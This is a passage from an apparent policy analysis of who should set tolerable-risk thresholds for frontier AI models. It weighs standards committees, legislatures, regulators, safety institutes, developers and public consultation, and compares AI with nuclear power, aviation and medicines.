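The effect of a committee's figure would depend on the law. In the EU, a company that stayed within a harmonised standard's figure would benefit from the presumption of conformity. If a committee tolerated a 5% yearly chance of a successful attack and the AI Office thought no one should accept more than 2%, a company at 4% could cite the standard in its defence. The committee would have made a political choice that officials would find hard to reverse.

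With a published figure, a government that disliked the 5% could also use the EU's objection procedure against a single number, whereas now it would have to find and dispute each developer's criterion. This safeguard works only if officials are prepared to say what they would accept instead, and none has done so yet.

Where the law doesn't refer to the standard, companies could ignore the threshold it sets. Developers who didn't take part in the committee would have little reason to adopt a strict limit, and a lax one would only make their own limits look respectable.

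A capability threshold in a standard would have a different weakness, because it goes out of date as conditions change. If a committee revised its standard every five years, the 10 points could stay in place long after a rise in attempted attacks had made them too lax for a 2% risk. The OECD participants also found it hard to translate between risks and capabilities, and said this uncertainty has led to many different ways of setting thresholds. Some warned against using the same standard for every danger, because cybercrime has a long record and loss of control over AI does not. The committee could standardise the calculation, including the assumptions a developer must state, and leave the inputs to a body that can update them in weeks.

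A committee could also leave the tolerable-risk level to developers but require them to disclose it. The draft European standard on AI risk management already requires a company to set criteria for acceptable risk. A standard for frontier models could require every developer to express its criterion in the same unit, such as the yearly probability that its models contribute to an event killing more than 1,000 people, and to publish it alongside its estimate of the actual risk. One company might then publish a limit of 0.1%, another 1%, and a third might have to report that it has none.

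Regulators could compare the companies, and staff who thought a release too dangerous could point to a number. But companies might treat the highest published figure as normal and move towards it, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared when they warned against using industry practice as the guide to acceptable risk. A government would still have to decide whether 1% was too high, but with the standard it would have a specific figure to judge.

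### Who else could choose the level?

Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that in those industries government agencies commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Companies must show that their products meet the agency's requirements, and inspectors check them repeatedly. AI companies mainly govern themselves, and Behrens and Özcan describe the conditions and responses in the companies' commitments as loosely defined.

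Their summary makes the older industries look simpler than they are. Aircraft manufacturers propose the severity rating for each failure, and the American nuclear regulator's safety goals are not binding rules. According to Behrens and Özcan, the acceptable frequency of reactor failure also differs between countries. It is 1 in 10,000 a year in the United States and 1 in 100,000 in France, while British regulators rely more on ALARP than on numbers. But within each country every operator follows the same rules, so an American reactor owner can't weaken its target to match a competitor's.

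Legislatures have the clearest authority to choose a tolerable level of risk, since voters can remove their members. But they are poorly placed to pick and update a number themselves, and those in California and New York have defined how much harm counts as a catastrophe without limiting its probability. A legislature could state the aim in words and leave an agency to turn it into a figure, as the US Congress did for nuclear power, although the agency did not set its safety goals until 32 years later.

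Raman and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI. Regulators would set the levels of harm that society accepts, and developers would have to show that their models don't exceed them. Developers would also estimate the risk of single catastrophic events, because they know their models better than the companies that build products on them. But a limit on severity alone would have the same gap as California's law, so the regulator would also need to set a probability. Raman and colleagues want thresholds that account for both severity and probability, although they don't set explicit red lines themselves.

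One country's agency can't limit the risk from models that companies develop elsewhere. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) therefore considers which groups of countries could write standards together through their safety institutes, the state-backed technical bodies that study and test AI models. It rates three possible groups:

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable task |
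|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, UK, EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A worldwide group, like the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

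The proposal lets the group with the lowest legitimacy set safety thresholds, on the reasoning that like-minded countries can agree quickly because they have similar values and a similar appetite for risk. This is a good reason to let them develop tests and capability thresholds, which need expertise and frequent revision, but a weaker reason to let them choose how much risk to accept. A pathogen released in Europe could kill people in India or Brazil, whose governments would have had no part in that choice. Similar values have also not produced quick agreement on the shared thresholds promised at Seoul.

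Safety institutes could still do much of the work needed to apply a tolerable-risk level. They have technical staff, some already test frontier models, and unlike ISO and IEC, they don't depend on income from selling standards. Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with the ISO/IEC committee appeared weak, although MLCommons, a consortium, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, have formal ties to it. An institute that set a capability threshold would still need a minister or a law to specify what risk the threshold should represent.

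Developers know the most about their models and can change a threshold in a day. They also profit from a release, and most of the people who would bear the harm are not their customers. These are reasons to have developers estimate risk, with outside checks, but to have someone else set the limit, even if a particular company has been careful so far.

Public opinion could guide any of these bodies. Participants in the OECD discussion agreed that thresholds depend heavily on value judgements, and that precise probabilities can hide this. They called for governments, developers, researchers, civil society and the public to take part continuously, though most participants were specialists. The OECD has also run an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds.

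Who takes part in setting thresholds can change the result. Raman and colleagues' first draft, published in November 2024, covered only deliberate misuse, such as help with weapons. After consulting people from universities, companies, civil society and government, they widened the list of intolerable risks to include slower harms such as large-scale discrimination. The more than 30 participants they name are mostly experts too, so the exercise is better evidence for consulting widely than for what the public would accept.

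Experts agree more readily on methods than on how much risk is tolerable. In a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society rated 50 practices for AI companies. Ninety-eight percent agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. A company could do all three and still accept a 5% chance of disaster, because none of these practices sets a limit on risk.

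Researchers have asked the public about acceptable risk in other fields. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how much safer each needed to be or how much riskier it could acceptably be. Respondents generally thought current risks were too high, but accepted more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the answers concerned things people already lived with, such as cars and power tools.

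A survey about AI catastrophes would be harder to interpret. Few people have a feel for the difference between a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and their answers may depend on whether the question mentions new medicines or only new weapons. Surveys on self-driving cars have found that people want them to be several times safer than human drivers, but there is no accident record for engineered pandemics to use as a similar baseline. A citizens' panel that heard evidence over several weekends could compare concrete options, such as releasing a model now with an estimated 1% risk or a year later with 0.2%. Its members could explain their choice, and a regulator could use their reasons when choosing a figure.
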